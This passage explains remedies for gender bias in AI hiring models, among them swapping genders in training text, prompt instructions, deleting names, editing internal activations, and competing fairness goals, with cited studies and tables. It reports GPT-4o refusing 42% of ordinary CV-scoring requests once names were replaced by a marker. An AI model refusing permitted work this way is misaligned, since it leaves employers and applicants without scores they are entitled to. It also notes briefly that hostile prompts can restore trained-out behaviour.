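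The steering results show that a large push along the vector can change who gets hired, but they don't show whether the tiny shifts caused by a name ever do. Hidden differences could still matter later, since Fuentes and Mueller cite research in which further training or hostile prompts brought back behaviour that developers had trained out of a model.

### Changing the training text

The most direct remedy is to change the training data, for example by adding a second copy of each document with the genders swapped. If 81 of every 100 gendered words near *engineer* are male, the copy adds 19 male words and 81 female ones, for a total of 100 each. Simply replacing the male words with female ones would leave no male engineers in the data.

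Nadkarni and colleagues made stereotyped answers less common by replacing pronouns, but some bias remained. Biderman and colleagues also made such answers less common by replacing pronouns, but their largest model overcorrected.

Swapping also creates false statements, for example about named people or pregnancy, so a developer has to decide which documents to leave alone. It leaves words such as *nurse* and *receptionist* close to each other. The balance may not last, because post-training can shift the genders a model assumes, as it did in OLMo 3's stories.

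### Telling the model to ignore gender

Most employers cannot retrain a model, but they can add an instruction to the prompt. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared such instructions with deleting the applicant's name. They converted 60 real CVs into the standard Japanese format and had five models score each one from 1 to 10 under 12 female and 12 male first names. The jobs were finance manager, secretary, doctor and nurse.

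With the names visible, women scored 0.16 points higher on average. The advantage was about as large for the male-dominated jobs, finance manager and doctor, as for the other two jobs, and slightly larger than for nurses. Lack of fit would predict a smaller advantage, or none, in the male-dominated jobs.

The instruction was to disregard name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The figures below are the average difference between women and men divided by the standard deviation of that difference. Positive figures mean the models favoured women.

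| Model | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at 0.34, and all five models still favoured women significantly after the instruction. In the main analysis, the instruction reduced the advantage by 0.02 points, which was not significant. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.07 points, so the instruction may have helped a little, but it did not come close to removing the bias. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording of the instruction.

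A similar request also changed little in the Bocconi study. Stronger instructions can overcorrect, as happened when the Bocconi researchers asked models to favour women and when Kazemi and colleagues asked for balanced stories.

### Deleting the name

The other remedy was a program that replaced names with a marker for a private person. It found every name, and the women's advantage in that analysis fell by 0.135 points, from 0.139 to almost zero.

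This result was to be expected, because the two versions of each CV differed only in the name. Once the program had removed it, the model received the same text twice, so no consistent gender gap was possible. The model still scored 17% of these identical pairs differently, but this small remaining variation was noise.

Real CVs contain clues to gender besides the name. The standard Japanese form includes a photograph, and CVs elsewhere mention women's colleges, hobbies and career breaks. Deleting the name would therefore do less for real applicants than it did in the experiment.

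GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused 42% of the requests in which the marker replaced the name. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute the refusals to the model's safety filter. An employer who used the marker with GPT-4o without checking for refusals could end up with no scores for a large share of its applicants.

### Editing a model's internal activity

A third approach leaves the CV as it is and removes gender from the numbers inside the model. A 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks takes this approach to make the model's decisions fairer. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite the study for its finding that instructions are unreliable in realistic hiring tasks.

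The same arithmetic used on word vectors can be applied to a model's internal activity. A researcher averages the activity over CVs with female names and subtracts the average for male names, which gives a direction for gender. Subtracting the part of each CV's activity that lies along this direction should give the rest of the model similar input for the female and male versions of a CV. Unlike deleting the name, this can also weaken the effect of other clues to gender, if they shift the activity in the same direction.

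Gonen and Goldberg's result is a reason to doubt that one subtraction removes all gender information. In a language model, the name also remains in the prompt, so later layers may recover the gender unless the edit covers them too. But gender information that survives does less harm if no model is trained to use it. Gonen and Goldberg warned about classifiers trained on the altered vectors, which can learn to use the remaining clues. A model that is edited while it scores CVs and receives no further training cannot learn to use more clues, although it may already rely on some that remain.

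An edit therefore needs two separate tests. The first checks whether a newly trained classifier can still recover gender from the model's internal activity, and the second checks whether otherwise identical CVs from men and women still get different decisions. An edit could fail the first test and pass the second, and the second is the one that matters to an applicant.

The edit can also remove gender where it is needed. Without gender, the same model would get the Spanish wrong when translating a sentence about a female doctor. An operator could switch the edit on only for hiring, but that requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models do not have.

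### Three goals for one job

All of these remedies need a target, and people who agree that a system is stereotyped can still disagree about what it should do instead. Suppose women hold 20% of the jobs in a branch of engineering. A firm gets 1,000 applications, 300 of them from women, and interviews 100 people. The women and men who apply are equally well qualified.

| Goal | Women interviewed | Men interviewed | Women's chance | Men's chance |
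|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| Workforce shares | 20 | 80 | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| No use of gender | 30 | 70 | 10% | 10% |

A system that meets any one of these goals misses the other two. Equal shares would do most to change who works in the field, but would make each woman more than twice as likely as each man to get an interview. Workforce shares would hold a woman back because few women had the job before her.

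Fuentes and Mueller take the third position. They call a model biased if gender affects its estimate of competence for people with the same profession and education. This definition suits hiring, but it doesn't correct for unfairness already reflected in the rest of the CV. If earlier employers gave women fewer chances to lead projects, a system that ignores gender will still score women lower for having led fewer. The definition also doesn't specify how much gender information to hide. Hiding names is easy, but Parasurama and Sedoc found that hiding every word that hints at gender eventually removes qualifications too.

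Whether a result is a problem can depend on the goal. Women hold about 11% of managerial positions in Japan, according to figures that Hoffstedde and colleagues cite. Someone who wants equal shares for women and men might welcome models that score women slightly higher for finance manager, by 0.16 points, while someone who wants models to ignore gender would regard that gap as discrimination against men.

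The third goal hardly applies to stories, because a writer who gives a character a gender has to choose one. The equal distances that Bolukbasi and colleagues aimed for in word vectors resemble equal shares. They also erase information about who does which job, which a historian studying old newspapers would want to keep.

Bai and colleagues argue against trying to erase associations entirely, because a model without them might be unable to detect stereotypes. For example, a program that checks job adverts for wording that could put women off has to connect *aggressive* with men. The sensible aim for that program is to keep the association but stop it from affecting decisions about people. Only tests of those decisions can show whether this has worked.
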